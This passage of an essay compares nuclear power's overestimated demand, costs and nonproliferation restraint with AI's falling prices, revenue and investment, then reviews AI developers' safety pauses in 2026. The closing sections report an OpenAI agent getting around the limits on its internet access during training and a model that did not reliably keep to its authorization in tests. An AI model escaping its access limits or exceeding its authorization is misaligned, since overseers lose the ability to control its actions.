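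Meanwhile, customers needed less electricity than planners had assumed. Before 1973, forecasters expected demand in industrial countries to keep growing by 7% to 8% a year, which doubles it roughly every ten years. In 1973, a French government commission predicted that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430, according to Global Chance, a French energy research group. Forecasters elsewhere also overestimated. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences shows a set of predictions of American energy use up to 2005, of which only one came close. That one was meant to show that the country could run on renewable energy, not to forecast demand.

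The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 made nuclear power more competitive with oil. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel cost a quarter as much as fuel oil for the same electricity, so a reactor would repay its higher construction cost in three or four years. But expensive oil also slowed the growth in demand, and utilities had to raise large sums for reactors when inflation and interest rates were very high.

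American forecasts for nuclear power had been falling since 1971, well before the major accidents, and none of the reactors that American utilities ordered between 1974 and 1978 was ever finished. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought new safety requirements and more delay, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 turned many European voters against nuclear power. Global Chance counts 138 American units that utilities canceled during planning or construction, more than the 103 that were running when it wrote.

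France and South Korea did better. France had one state-owned utility, which built a few standard designs repeatedly, and nuclear power came to supply around 70% of its electricity. Even so, the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reported in 2012 that construction costs had risen in constant euros from €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, to €2,060 at Chooz, which opened around 2000. France also built more than it needed because it had overestimated demand. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that South Korea's costs roughly halved between its first reactors and those of the 2000s, although its Korean figures come from the country's own utility.

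The most recent American reactors ran late and over budget, as those of the 1970s had. Georgia Power and its partners expected two new units at the Vogtle plant to cost $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion including financing, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt.

### Nuclear power's share today

Nuclear plants generated a record amount of electricity in 2024, but only 14 terawatt-hours more than in 2006, the previous record year. Their share of world electricity was 9%, the lowest in four decades, as pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reports. The share peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s.

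The IAEA has become more hopeful again. Its 2026 projections, reported in World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, show capacity rising from 377 GW at the end of 2025 to between 641 and 1,045 GW in 2050 and between 696 and 1,284 GW in 2060. ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026) relays that claim from Rafael Grossi, but it fits only the upper 2060 figure. The lower one is less than double today's capacity, and even the upper one is about a third of what the IAEA once expected for 2000.

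Up to 284 GW of the high projection would come from small modular reactors, which companies hope to make largely in factories (Hunt, 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*). Very few are running, so the high projection, like the forecasts of 1967, relies on reactors with almost no operating record.

### AI on the same scale

Sam Altman of OpenAI borrowed Strauss's phrase in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was well within grasp. He expected the cost of intelligence to eventually fall to near the cost of the electricity that runs the computers.

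He has better evidence than Strauss did. The 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance that Gomes cites took 23 months, so the price halved about every three months, whereas the cost of building an American reactor was rising. But developers still meter their most capable models, and charge business customers for each word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. The objection from Cleveland also applies, because an AI company's largest costs are data centers, chips and training, which someone has to pay for however little one more answer costs.

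Customers have spent more as prices fell. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025. In August 2026 The Business Times put it above $40 billion, and six weeks later Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures assume that sales from a recent month or quarter will continue at the same rate for a year, and nobody outside the companies has audited them.

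The world's reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $135 billion at an assumed wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. If the higher reports are right, two AI companies now take in about as much as all the world's nuclear plants. If OpenAI's true figure is closer to $40 billion, the two companies take in about three-quarters as much.

Investment is much larger than revenue. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings that year, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Some of the money is for ordinary cloud computing, but most of the increase is for AI. The spending reflects what these companies expect AI to earn, much as the 75 reactor orders reflected what utilities expected from nuclear power in the 1960s.

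So far, studies find that AI tools have raised activity more than output. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These results show that AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of what their customers have gained. Large gains could still come later, since companies may need years to reorganize their work around a new tool.

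### Which AI forecasts missed, and in which direction

Forecasts of AI models' test scores have mostly been too low. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, a model solved nearly 98% of a corrected version. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, wrote in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Revenue has also grown faster than sellers expected. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year, but that in the first quarter it had grown at an annual rate of about 80-fold.

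Forecasts of how soon AI would take over people's work have more often been too early than too late. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. His forecast was also too early, but much closer than Hinton's. Fourteen months later, by Anthropic's count, AI was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own products and systems, and Anthropic uses AI more heavily than most firms.

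Nuclear forecasters made a similar mistake. Engineers were right that large reactors would work, but planners were wrong about how much the reactors would cost and how many of them customers would need. Unlike nuclear power, AI has become cheaper with experience. It is still unknown whether its customers will gain enough to justify $725 billion a year in investment.

### Did disappointment make restraint affordable?

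A government that refuses a sale, or a company that delays a product, gives up what it would have earned. Nuclear power earned less than people hoped, so governments lost little by canceling reprocessing plants or turning buyers away. If AI earns far more, governments and companies will lose more money by showing the same restraint.

The argument that restraint was easier because nuclear power was worth less than expected is most convincing for plutonium. Goodman and Krymm assumed that by 2000 countries outside the communist bloc would have 856 GW of fast breeders, which are reactors that make more fissile material than they consume. A large breeder runs on several tonnes of plutonium, hundreds of times the eight kilograms that the IAEA tries to track. Supplying those breeders would have required reprocessing plants all over the world, and inspectors have had trouble measuring the material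 that passes through just one, at Rokkasho. Governments never had to choose between such an industry and their own safety, because slow growth and cheap uranium made the industry unnecessary. The countries that expected the most from plutonium also gave up the least. France and Japan, which had little fuel of their own, kept reprocessing after the United States stopped.

But governments accepted inspection and export rules while they still expected nuclear power to be enormously valuable. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, a year after the AEC raised its forecast for 1980 to about 150 GW. The main exporters wrote their first common guidelines in the mid-1970s, when the IAEA was predicting 3,600 GW by the end of the century. The expected value of nuclear power gave many governments a reason to accept the treaty's bargain.

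High expectations also encouraged the careless exports of the early years. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee said it would be "catastrophic" to lose the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union. Holl and colleagues note that six years later no American power reactor was economically competitive. Commercial value was only part of the attraction. Di Nucci (2019) writes in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* that governments created a civilian industry partly to make developing nuclear weapons look legitimate. Exporters did not become strict when nuclear power proved disappointing. The United States dropped its old conditions for Saudi Arabia in 2026, when nuclear power was supplying about 9% of the world's electricity.

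A technology's expected value therefore seems to matter more than its eventual value. AI may not become easier to control if it disappoints investors, because by then developers may already have published the weights of dangerous models. American officials similarly published reactor designs in the 1950s, long before anyone knew what reactors would earn.

The cost of restraint also depends on what is given up. A ban costs whatever the forbidden activity would have earned, while inspection costs little and doesn't cost more when the electricity is worth more. The IAEA's safeguards budget, about $200 million a year, is around 0.15% of the $135 billion estimated above for the world's nuclear electricity. The true share is higher, because operators and national regulators have their own costs, and because the agency inspects only a small part of the industry in the countries with nuclear weapons.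 Japan and South Korea depend heavily on nuclear power and accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

With AI too, great commercial value is a much stronger objection to a halt than to testing. Suppose a new model would add $14 billion a year to a developer's revenue, a fifth of the highest figure reported for OpenAI. Holding the model back for 30 days of outside testing, as Hassabis proposes, would cost the developer a little over $1 billion, and it could keep selling its older models in the meantime. The kind of halt Scher and colleagues want would cost the developer all the revenue from that model and every later one.

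A valuable technology can also make restraint easier to enforce, because a customer that depends on it, as Taiwan did in the 1970s, has more to lose if the supplier cuts it off.

### Delays in 2026

AI developers held back several times in 2026, even though they had far more money at stake than any reactor company did. After the break-ins during cyber tests that summer, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' cyber skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

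In September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Meta also said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

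These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept a delay even when its product is extremely valuable. They are weaker evidence about longer or costlier restraint. The companies kept selling their existing models, so they put off future revenue but lost little at the time. They also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. By the end of that month, according to Bloomberg, it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

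Competition has already weakened one promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A delay costs a company much more if its customers move to a rival in the meantime, and the loss grows with the amount those customers spend. In September Amodei proposed that developers coordinate the pace of progress. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.
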